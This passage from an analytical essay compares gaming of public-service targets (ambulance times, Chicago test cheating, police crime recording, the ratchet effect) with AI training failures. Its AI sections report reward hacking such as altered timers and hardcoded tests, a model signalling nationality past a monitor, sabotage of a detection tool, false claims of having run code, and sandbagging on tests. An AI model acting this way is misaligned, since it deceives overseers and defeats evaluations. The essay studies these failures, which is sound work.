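where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that the most anyone could gain over all time is 10. A judge who sees 48 steps can then be wrong by no more than 0.06. But if $\gamma$ is 0.99, the most anyone could gain is 100 and the possible error after 48 steps is still 61. Hindsight gives strong guarantees when the future matters much less than the present, and weak ones in the cases that worried Smith, such as prevention.

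### Short-sightedness as a safeguard

Longer horizons carry their own risk, because a model that carries out a task in several steps may learn to do something early on that raises its later reward in a way nobody intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid world containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score with both. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25, they earn 0.90 and 1.75 points respectively.

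Ordinary training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces blocking the camera. The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credits an action only with

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the actual result. Blocking the camera earns nothing at the time, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it, so training does not reinforce it. The overseer does not even need to know that the trick exists.

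Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned a reward according to how many of its own tests the code passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but kept the reward for the code from influencing how the model learned to write tests. The resulting model earned less reward in training but did better on a held-out set of thorough tests.

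In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to get around the monitor by conveying nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed the tone. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

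The trick reappeared when the overseer's estimate was based on observed results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval for the rewritten application. The model in training learned to signal the nationality to the copy through the application's tone.

Showing the judge what happened next did improve Liang and colleagues' chatbots, but their later result was a better measure than the one in the loan task. A shopper who needs an 8K television is better off if she gets one, so seeing whether she did corrected a misleading first impression. In the loan task, the later score was itself faulty because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with faults in a single answer, such as flattery, which MONA does not prevent, but they think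 foresight combined with other checks will be safer for very capable models.

MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. In January 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. Their language tasks had only two steps. For the programming task, they had to instruct the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this instruction affected how it learned.

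A manager who ignores what happens after she leaves does damage because nobody else in the scheme is looking ahead. Under MONA, the overseer is responsible for looking ahead, but an overseer who cared mainly about this year's figures, as a minister might, would produce a model that neglected the future just as the manager does.

Myopia has a clearer counterpart in AI training than suboptimization does. Models have no careers to protect, but rewarding them before the consequences appear can produce the same short-sightedness. The shopping experiments isolate this effect more clearly than the job-training studies could, but only for consequences that appear within minutes. If a chatbot gradually makes its users worse at thinking for themselves, neither their first ratings nor a simulated purchase would reveal it.

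## How can a score rise without the performance it stands for?

Neglect, cost-shifting and short-sightedness can all occur while the measured work really improves. In measure fixation and misrepresentation, the score itself is misleading. In measure fixation, people change what they do to improve the measure rather than the result it stands for, as with the "hello nurse". Misrepresentation means altering the record, and the work may not change at all. For example, Goddard and colleagues heard of NHS staff under pressure to keep down the rate of D&Cs, a minor operation on the womb. The official returns counted only the first procedure listed for each patient, so staff could lower the reported rate by listing the D&C second, without surgeons doing any fewer.

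An auditor could catch this by comparing the returns with the patients' notes, but the same check would reveal nothing wrong with the hello nurse's records.

### Eight minutes to reach an emergency

In 1996 the government told English ambulance services to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains the medical reasoning. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that crews had reached within 14 minutes, only 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived in 8 minutes, and 10% if they had arrived in 5.

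The deadline for the target was March 2001, but only 3 of 32 ambulance trusts met it in the year to that month. The target became part of the published star ratings in 2002, and 26 of 31 trusts were meeting it by 2004–05. The ratings included no 8-minute target for less urgent calls, and in each of the five years only one trust reached 75% of those calls within 8 minutes. Wales had the same target for category A but no star ratings. Its ambulance service missed the target, even after the government lowered it to 65% and then 60%.

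Part of the English improvement came from sending whatever vehicle would stop the clock. The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, and that could be a paramedic's motorbike. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) reported that for a quarter of patients who needed hospital treatment, the first vehicle could not take them there. More than a million people a year had this "hidden wait" for a vehicle that could. It also reported that services often sent several vehicles to the same patient in a race to stop the clock.

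Sending a paramedic on a motorbike may be what the target was meant to encourage when a patient is in cardiac arrest, because a paramedic with a defibrillator can restart the heart. When a stroke patient needs to get to hospital, sending the motorbike mostly improves the figures. The same response can therefore be good care in one case and measure fixation in another, and you can't tell which from the response times. In 2017 NHS England changed the rule so that only the most appropriate response would stop the clock.

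Some trusts also changed the recorded response times. The Commission for Health Improvement, which then inspected the NHS in England, found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of over 8 minutes to under 8. When it reanalysed the data from every English service, it found signs of this in about a third of trusts.

The inspectors did this by plotting how many calls had each response time. Normally the number of calls falls somewhat unevenly as response times get longer, with no jump at 8 minutes, because traffic and distance don't depend on the target. In some trusts the number dropped abruptly just past 8 minutes, and one trust had a large spike at 8 minutes. Where the inspectors saw a clear break, they fitted a line to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number.

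Suppose successive ten-second intervals before the 8-minute mark contain 60, 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 calls. The line predicts 258 calls in the following minute. If the record has only 150, then 108 calls are missing, or 3% of the total for a trust with 3,600 emergencies. This gap is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how many calls staff moved, because any moved calls were also used to fit the line and may have raised the prediction.

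A spike can also have an innocent cause. One trust had spikes at every full minute because staff who entered times by hand had rounded them. Bunching is even weaker evidence where people can speed up as the limit approaches. Bevan and Hood cite a study of accident and emergency departments, which had to deal with patients within four hours. Times peaked at the limit there too. A doctor who sees that a patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes can hurry, but an ambulance driver in traffic can do much less to speed up.

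The inspectors estimated that corrections had improved a trust's result by at most 6%, whereas results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Most of the improvement in recorded times was therefore probably real. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, call this pattern "gilding the lily": people make a genuine improvement, then manipulate the figures to make up the remaining shortfall.

The definition of an emergency left more room for manipulation. Trusts decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls they put there varied fivefold. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put calls in category A only if they expected to reach them in time, or reclassified calls afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but a large difference in classification could affect a trust's score more than a few altered times.

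The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust had contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that 6 of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had named the service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and it had changed its leadership at least twice in the meantime.

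### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for signs that teachers or administrators in Chicago's schools had cheated, for example by altering answer sheets after a test. They could not observe the cheating itself, so they examined pupils' answers to every question in a standard multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. The data covered grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, more than 40,000 classroom-years in all.

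Their first indicator uses the fact that a false gain does not last. If a teacher corrects her pupils' answers in May, the pupils know no more than before, and their scores should fall back or stagnate the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked classrooms by the average gain of their pupils and calculated

$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the classroom's rank this year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and $g_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same pupils' gain next year. A class at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71, while a class in the middle both times scores 0.5.

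The second indicator combines four signs of tampering in the answers themselves. One is a block of identical answers to consecutive questions, when such a block is very unlikely given the pupils' backgrounds and past scores. Another is a pattern of right answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones. The other two measure how closely pupils' answers agree across the test, and whether they agree much more on some questions than on others. In one suspect classroom, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive difficult questions near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 school years on average, compared with 0.9 for all classes, and its scores fell the next year.

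Either indicator can be high by chance, so the estimate depends on how often both are high together. In its simplest form, the number of cheating classrooms is at least

$$N_{\text{both}} - N \times S \times A,$$

where $N$ is the number of classrooms, $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number that are high on both indicators, and $S$ and $A$ are the shares of honest classrooms that are high on each. If both shares are 5%, chance alone should produce 2.5 such classrooms in 1,000. If there are 15, at least 12 or so need another explanation. The actual calculation also allowed for some correlation between the indicators in honest classrooms.

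Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, or about 200 classrooms. They tested their detection method by tampering with the data. When they corrected six answers for half of a class, the method caught more than half of the crude alterations made in a block and over a third of those scattered at random. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught fewer than 4%. It found no cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classrooms.

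The method would also have flagged an honest teacher nearly 40% of the time if her students had made gains as large as those in the most extreme simulated cheating. Gains that large occurred in only about one classroom in 1,000, so these errors hardly affect the overall estimate, but they would matter a great deal to a teacher who was wrongly flagged.

Incentives affected cheating. In 1996 the city began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in average or better ones. It was most common in third grade, the only grade where teachers could give the test to their own class.

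A retest provided much more direct evidence. In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose classrooms to take the test again under close supervision. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), they chose 117 classrooms, some with suspicious answers and large gains, some with large gains but normal answers, and some at random. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by more than a full school year. In reading, scores rose slightly in the classrooms with large gains but normal answers, and fell slightly in the random sample. If the large gains had been luck, scores should have dropped in both groups that had them.

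Jacob and Levitt left out one practice that could fit either of Smith's two categories. In some classrooms, almost every pupil's answers ended in a long string of Bs, or of alternating Bs and Cs. The test had no penalty for guessing, so filling the blanks could only help. The answer sheets don't show whether teachers told pupils beforehand to guess B when time ran out, which would be measure fixation, or filled in the blanks themselves after the pupils had left, which would be misrepresentation.

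### Crimes that never entered the books

Most of the English and American manipulation made it look as if something had happened when it had not. Police figures can also mislead by omission. When officers record fewer crimes, the area looks safer, and the crimes they leave out can't count as unsolved.

*Crime-recording* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), examined this in all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Inspectors started with over 8,000 reports of crime to the police rather than looking for odd patterns in the crime figures. They decided under the official rules which reports the police should have recorded, then checked whether the police had done so.

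According to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, police failed to record 19% of crimes in the audit period, November 2012 to October 2013, or more than 800,000 a year. The two figures are consistent if police recorded about 3.4 million crimes a year.

The gaps varied by type of offence. Channel 4 News' *800,000 crimes 'unrecorded every year'* (2014) reported that a third of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences had gone unrecorded. The inspectors also reviewed more than 3,000 decisions to cancel a recorded crime, known as "no-criming", and found fault with 20%. Public Sector Executive described a case in which social services told a force that a father had hit his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon and left bruises. The force did not record a crime, although the rules required it to accept a report from someone acting for the victim.

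It is unclear how much of this was misrepresentation, because a re-audit shows that the record differs from what happened, but not why. HMIC said it had inspected the integrity of the data, not of the police. In its interim report, it blamed poor knowledge of the rules, inadequate training and weak supervision, which can all cause errors even if nobody wants a lower figure. But in a survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who decided whether to record crimes reported performance and other pressures. The chief constable who led on crime recording, quoted in NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), named "target culture" as one of the causes, along with workload and misunderstanding of the rules.

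The safest reading is that 19% measures the inaccuracy of the figures, and that an unknown part of it came from deliberate manipulation. In Chicago, most of what Jacob and Levitt found was probably intentional, because carelessness is unlikely to produce a block of nine identical answers, but they had to estimate how much they had missed.

| Test | What gives the manipulation away | Innocent explanation | What it can miss |
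|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching at a threshold | Too many results just inside the limit and too few just outside | Rounding, or real haste near the limit | Changes far from the limit |
| Implausible patterns | Answers that honest pupils would rarely produce, with gains that vanish | An exceptional teacher | Small or scattered changes, or extra time |
| Supervised retest | Scores that fall when outsiders run the test | Luck the first time, which a comparison group can reveal | Pupils who have learned the test's tricks |
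| Re-audit from the original reports | Events missing from the record | Ignorance of the rules | Events that left no trace to follow |

All four tests look for a false record, and none of them would have caught the motorbikes.

### Reward hacking

The AI counterpart of measure fixation is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward or test score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It is common in programming, where developers can score a model's work by running tests on it. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) describes a mild form, in which the model occasionally wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected instead of solving the general problem. For example, a program meant to sort any list of names could contain the sorted versions of the three lists in the test. It would pass, and the record of the pass would be accurate, but it would fail on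 a fourth list.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported more elaborate cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster, but it altered the timer so that the program appeared fast. METR found that o3 reward hacked in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the code that calculated its score, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger and more varied set. The rate evidently depends heavily on what a model can see and change, so a single figure for how often a model cheats means little.

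Strictly, the timer example belongs with that of the ambulance trusts that corrected their times, since the model changed the measurement and not the speed. AI researchers use "reward hacking" for both changing the measurement and memorising answers, much as other writers use "gaming" for several of Smith's patterns. But the distinction matters to a developer, because more varied tests may catch a program that handles only three lists but won't help if the model can rewrite the results.

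*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this behaviour by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions fails, so every pass means that the model put the tests ahead of the instructions. On one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tasks. The honest pass rate is zero by design, whereas Jacob and Levitt had to estimate how often honest classrooms in Chicago would look suspicious. However, the artificial contradiction may make the behaviour more frequent than in ordinary work.

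Developers also meet this problem in their own training, as with the leaked solutions in the 2026 report *Maco-RL*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic studied what else a model learns from cheating in training. Its researchers started with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it material that included documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One trick was to end the test program early with the signal that normally means success.

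The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about deceiving them, followed by a reassuring answer. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but much of its misbehaviour in programming tasks remained.

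The experiment shows what can happen but not how often, because Anthropic deliberately supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks. When the training instructions said that such tricks were acceptable, the model went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. That suggests the harm came less from the trick than from learning it as something forbidden. A human parallel would be a clerk who falsifies one set of figures and goes on to lie about others, though the ambulance and Chicago evidence doesn't show this happening.

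The basic mechanism is very similar to measure fixation. In both cases the score is accurate, but the manager or model has found an easier way to earn it, which the controller's definition of success allowed. The hospital manager knows what the target was for and may be reluctant to defeat that purpose. METR's results make it doubtful that models lack this knowledge. When METR asked o3 ten times whether a user would want this sort of cheating, the model answered no every time.

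### When a model reports on its own work

A programmer who asks an AI system to fix a bug usually reads its summary before its code, if she reads the code at all. She therefore relies on the system to report on its own work, the same arrangement that made misrepresentation so easy in hospitals.

Transluce, a research organisation, collected false reports of this kind in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model could not run code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have done so, and sometimes defended the claim when challenged. In one conversation, it said it had run a calculation on its own laptop. In another, it gave a number it claimed to have tested and found prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

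OpenAI tested its models for false confidence by asking them questions about scientific charts after removing the charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample meant to represent real conversations, OpenAI found deceptive responses in 4.8% of cases for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The rates from this sample are a better guide to ordinary use, because the chart test was designed to provoke false confidence, but they depend on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as deception.

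Training can encourage a model to claim falsely that it tested its work when the grader cannot reliably check the claim. Suppose a grader gives 8 points for "I tested this and it works", 5 for "I have not tested this", and 0 for a false claim it catches. If it catches one false claim in five, a false claim scores 6.4 points on average, more than the honest answer. The honest answer scores higher only if the grader catches more than three in eight.

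Smith defines misrepresentation as deliberate, and it is hard to say whether a model's false report is. But misreporting can be detected without settling intent. HMIC could establish that a fifth of crimes were missing from police figures without deciding what each officer had intended, and a developer can likewise compare a model's report with the log of what it did. If misrepresentation means only that a report doesn't match what happened, the two cases are closely comparable. They are less comparable in motive, because a model may produce a false report by imitating how confident people write, without aiming to conceal anything.

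Penalising what a monitor detects can also train a model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

### Choosing which scores to publish

Companies can mislead by choosing which accurate scores to show. Hospital staff similarly left out clinics that had run late. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused large AI developers of showing scores selectively. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The organisation LMArena turned the votes into a ranking that developers often quoted in their announcements.

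The study found that LMArena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing the highest of many scores partly selects for luck, as with the ten versions of the model tested for honesty.

Singh and colleagues also argued that the leading developers received far more of the Arena's data than others did. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely available parameters shared 29.7%. They also trained a model with and without such data. Adding the data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its results on a separate test of general knowledge. The training had changed the model itself, so this part of the complaint concerns measure fixation.

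LMArena replied within days that the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said its policy prevented developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it published scores only for models they had released. It rejected the study's simulation of the advantage from private testing, comparing it to assuming that all basketball players are equally good and then calling the best shooter lucky. It also objected that the related test used an automatic judge and a fixed set of questions instead of votes from the Arena's visitors.

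The reply has a point that versions can really differ in quality. If one of 27 versions is better, choosing it is ordinary product development, and fresh votes after the release will gradually correct a lucky score. But a reader who sees one score and does not know about the other 26 cannot judge how much luck to allow for, and smaller developers who tested once did not have the same chance of a lucky score. The critics had an interest as well, since several worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The complaint about disclosure seems to me well founded, but the size of the advantage remains in dispute.

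Meta gave a clearer example in April 2025, when it announced a high Arena score for an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. That version was tuned for conversation and was not the one people could download. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made this clearer. Once voters had tried the downloadable version, it ranked far lower. Nobody had altered any votes, but the high score did not measure the performance of the version people could download.

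Because people made these choices, Smith's pattern applies here with little translation.

### Does a second metric turn the first pattern into the second?

A controller who discovers measure fixation usually thinks of adding a metric for whatever the first one missed. The new metric makes tactics that raise only the first score less useful, but it doesn't make real improvement any easier, and changing the record may then be the easiest way to score well.

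Suppose a manager can reach her target in three ways and chooses the least burdensome. Improving the service has a burden of 10, altering the record 6, and using a tactic that raises the score without improving the service 3. The burden of altering the record includes her dislike of lying and the risk of getting caught. With one metric, she uses the tactic. If a second metric exposes the tactic, she alters the record instead. If outsiders collect the second metric and this raises the burden of altering the record to 12, she improves the service.

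The ambulance case offers some support for this reasoning. Each category of call had its own standard, so a crew that arrived too late for category A might still be in time for category B. The 2006 audit found that some services had changed the category after the job to fit the time achieved. Having more standards had given staff another way to meet one by changing the record. Bevan and Hamblin still wanted an additional measure, the share of cardiac arrest patients whose heartbeat returned. If response times improved and that share did not, the discrepancy would need explaining.

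None of the three public-service cases compares conduct before and after a controller added a metric, so the conversion is plausible but unproven. It seems likely only when the new metric blocks the tactic that raised the score without improving performance, real improvement takes substantial resources, and the people under pressure record the data for both metrics. If any of these conditions is missing, a second metric may simply help.

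In AI training, the developer largely determines whether the third condition holds. If the second metric is a grader's opinion of the model's own summary, the model can satisfy it with a false claim, and training may well take the model from writing useless code to writing useless code with a convincing report. A false report does not raise the score if the second metric comes from running the finished program on tests that the model can neither see nor change.

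## Why do those measured hold back, stay near the average or stop changing?

Ambulance staff who alter a response time want this month's figure to look better than it is. But most managers face the same indicators year after year, and a very good figure can cause them trouble later, because their superiors may demand it again or because an unusual result may attract attention. If the controller keeps the same indicators for too long, a service may also go on producing what those indicators measure after better ways of working have appeared.

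### How a good year can count against a manager

Gaming in Smith's narrow sense means holding back now to get easier targets later. Suppose a hospital could save 6% of its budget by reorganising its wards, and has no other savings to make. Each year the controller requires it to save at least 2 percentage points more than it was saving the year before. The manager can reorganise all the wards at once, or a third of them each year.

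| | Saving in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Targets met | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 of 3 | 18 points |
| A third each year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 of 3 | 12 points |

A hospital that makes all its savings in the first year can't reach the 8 points it needs to meet the next target. A manager who saves more slowly meets every target, although her hospital has wasted 6% of a year's budget. In the controller's records, she has improved steadily, while her quicker colleague had one good year and then stopped improving.

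The slower plan pays only because the controller rewards managers for meeting targets and doesn't know that 6 points are available. If she paid for each new point saved, both managers would earn the same and the quick one would get the money sooner.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Paying by the point is less help when a manager has to work for the gain again every year. Suppose each point above target earns her £1,000, each point below costs her £1,000, and next year's target moves halfway towards this year's result. If she works harder for one year and gains an extra point, she earns £1,000. But next year's target is then half a point higher than it would have been, which costs her £500, and the following year's is a quarter of a point higher, which costs £250. If she stays in post for $n$ years, counting this one, the extra point is worth

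$$1000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

pounds. That is £1,000 if she leaves at the end of the year, £250 if she stays for three years and about £16 if she stays for seven.

Smith therefore expected gaming mainly from managers who thought they would stay in their jobs for a long time. This makes it hard for a controller to reduce both gaming and myopia. A chief executive who will soon leave has little reason to care about the distant future or to fear next year's target. If she expected to stay longer, she would be more careful about the future but also more inclined to hold back.

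### From the Soviet plan to the efficiency index

Soviet planners usually judged a factory by its improvement on the previous year, so its director faced the same problem as the hospital manager. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote in 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A director who aimed for exactly 100% would miss the plan whenever a delivery came late, so the extra 5% was a sensible margin. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a study by Carolyn Heinrich in which local American job-training administrators also built margins into their performance standards to reduce the risk of missing them.

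Soviet planners could have set demanding but realistic targets if directors had told them what the factories could do. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Joseph Berliner's view that enough people did so in "heroic periods", but that these were exceptional. The ministries that supervised the factories tended to overlook the gaming or even encourage it, because their own success depended on the same production figures.

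Bevan and Hood also explain why honesty may not last under such a regime. Some managers, whom they call "honest triers", share the controller's aims and do not manipulate anything, though they don't advertise their failures. Others share the aims but will game the system if they have a reason and an opportunity. Over several rounds, the honest triers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and may begin to behave like the others. The ratchet makes this disadvantage obvious, because a manager who does her best in the first year gets a harder target than a colleague who held back.

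The NHS efficiency index had much the same effect on the managers whom Goddard and colleagues interviewed. Several compared their dealings with their superiors to a game of chess. Each side knew the other was acting strategically and allowed for it. Managers behaved this way partly because so much depended on the index, sometimes including explicit rewards for senior staff.

The trust that let its performance slip seems to have done so both to make next year's target easier and out of concern for its nurses. Either reason alone could lead a trust to the same decision. Its medical director spoke of "a plan of sliding down the table" and pointed out that everyone wanted to be seen climbing it. But he also said that by the second and third years the trust had begun to doubt whether working its staff harder and holding down wages was the right way to run a hospital.

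Some trusts avoided this problem by negotiating with the health authority. If a large gain came from something that could happen only once, such as closing a ward and moving its services, the two sides could agree to expect less the following year. Respondents said such agreements had become easier to reach over time. They work where the authority can check that the gain will not recur, but it usually lacks the information to do so. Some managers thought gaming the targets wasted too much time and preferred not to do it.

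A related tactic needs only one round. Goddard and Smith suggest that family doctors may prescribe fewer generic drugs than they could in the baseline year, so that the next year's target is modest. Goddard and colleagues also heard that regional offices often rescued trusts that overspent, so a trust could benefit from missing its financial target by an amount too small to cause alarm. One trust said that a neighbour had earned five stars on the Patient's Charter by overspending and would not have to make up the deficit the next year. One trust's accusation against another is weak evidence, but the incentive to overspend was clear.

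The interviews and the Soviet record leave little doubt that the ratchet exists. Bevan and Hood add that a later study by Goddard's group found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. It is much harder to estimate how much improvement the health service lost this way, because that would require knowing how well each trust could have done, which the ratchet gives trusts a reason to conceal.

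### One target for everybody

A controller can avoid the ratchet by setting the same target for every organisation, whatever each achieved last year. Bevan and Hood explain that this tends to create another problem, because although organisations below the target have a reason to improve, those above it can let their performance fall without penalty. Suppose three hospitals treat 62%, 80% and 92% of their patients on time, and the controller sets a target of 75%. If the weakest improves to 75% and the other two drop to it, all three meet the target, but their average falls from 78% to 75%.

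Bevan and Hood call this crowding around the target a threshold effect. A common target can also reward the wrong hospital. If the target is that nobody waits more than 12 months, a hospital fails when it treats 990 of its 1,000 patients within a month but leaves ten waiting for 13 months. A hospital that makes all 1,000 wait for 11 months meets the target, although almost every patient would choose the first hospital.

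Basing each target on past performance brings the ratchet back, so a controller who weakens either effect tends to strengthen the other. This is because a common target doesn't reflect how much better a strong hospital could do, while a target based on last year's result lets that hospital decide how much the controller finds out about its ability.

Bevan and Hood distinguish ratchet and threshold effects from output distortions, in which an organisation meets its target by neglecting significant work that nobody measures, as with the cancelled follow-up appointments in Bristol. They call all three "gaming", a much wider use of the word than Smith's. In a pure ratchet or threshold effect, the measured work itself is worse than it could have been, so adding indicators for unmeasured work would not help.

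Their evidence for threshold effects in the NHS is thinner than their evidence for output distortions. They read the English ambulance figures as a sign that trusts aimed to reach the 75% target but not to exceed it, and they report strong allegations that some trusts moved depots from the countryside into towns. Moving them could help a service reach more patients within 8 minutes overall, but people in remote villages would wait longer, and this would also limit how far the service could exceed its target. But each further point above 75% may also have been more expensive than the last. The figures look the same whether a trust stops there because the next improvement costs too much or because nobody asks for more.

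### Would an AI model hold back?

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. The incentive would be clearest on a test of dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A developer who sees a high score may restrict the model, delay its release or train the ability away. A model that could foresee these outcomes and tended to avoid them might deliberately get some answers wrong.

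In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published joint work on covert misbehaviour by models. In one kind of test, models came across a document saying that a high score would count against them, and some then deliberately answered questions wrongly. OpenAI also trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour then became much less common, but the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test.

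The researchers found that models misbehaved less when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. But this evaluation awareness is not in itself evidence of holding back. In these tests it made the models look better, whereas a manager who games a target in Smith's sense accepts looking worse. The awareness matters for gaming because a model must be able to tell when it is being measured in order to lower its score only then.

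The tests for sandbagging also involve only one score and one consequence, whereas the ratchet has repeated rounds. This makes them more like the family doctor's baseline year than the factory director's career. In a true ratchet, a model would expect a series of tests, each made harder by its last result, and its behaviour would depend on how it would do in the later ones. Researchers also gave the model its reason to hold back in a document they wrote, whereas NHS managers learned from experience how their superiors set targets.

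People in AI companies can hold back even when the model does not. A company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities may find a low score convenient, and can get one by making little effort to bring out those abilities. A research team whose next target depends on its last result is in the same position as an NHS trust, and could save an improvement for a later quarter.

Models can hold back to avoid a good score, at least when the test makes the consequence obvious, but the ratchet effect has no established counterpart in their behaviour. Unlike ministries, developers can check for hidden ability by training a copy of the model on similar questions. If the copy's score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability all along.

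### Safety in the middle

Some managers compare themselves with others rather than with their own past. Goddard and Smith give the example of a surgical unit whose survival rate is about average. The figure looks satisfactory, so the unit may stop looking for ways to save more patients. This complacency doesn't require any fear of the controller or any plan for next year. The surgeons might improve at once if they learned that hospitals with similar patients were doing better.

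Convergence is more calculated, as with the NHS managers who stayed in the middle of the range to keep out of the headlines. Suppose a manager thinks a result in the bottom tenth could get her fired, while one in the top tenth would bring visitors, questions about her methods and a harder target. If a top result brings her little else, the middle is the best place for her, and telling her that other hospitals do better will not change her mind.

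The NHS's planned traffic-light ratings could have encouraged both attitudes. Goddard and Smith worried that yellow organisations would stay yellow unless the rewards for turning green justified the extra effort. Staying yellow out of contentment would be complacency, while doing so to avoid attention would be convergence. The boundary between yellow and green is also a threshold, so the same colour could result from three different motives.

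Hospitals may cluster around a figure because it is a fixed target or because they want to stay near the average. A change in the national average would help to distinguish these explanations. If it rises to 85%, hospitals aiming for a fixed target of 75% should stay there, while those trying to stay near the average should move with it. A single year's results cannot show which is happening, and the published evidence consists mostly of managers' remarks.

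Imitation can make organisations more alike even when none of them wants to be average. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite American researchers who argued that heavy use of benchmarks had led mediocre universities to copy the outward appearance of prestigious ones instead of improving their teaching. This is closer to measure fixation, because those universities were trying to look exceptional. Van Thiel and Leeuw also cite a writer who warned that defining university subjects by minimum achievements could lower standards. That would be a threshold effect, because students who could go further would have less reason to.

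### Do trained models converge?

Models often give less varied answers after training on human preferences. A user who asks ten times for a short story may get ten similar openings. In a common form of this training, the developer rewards good answers but also applies a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The ideal result gives each answer $y$ a probability of

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

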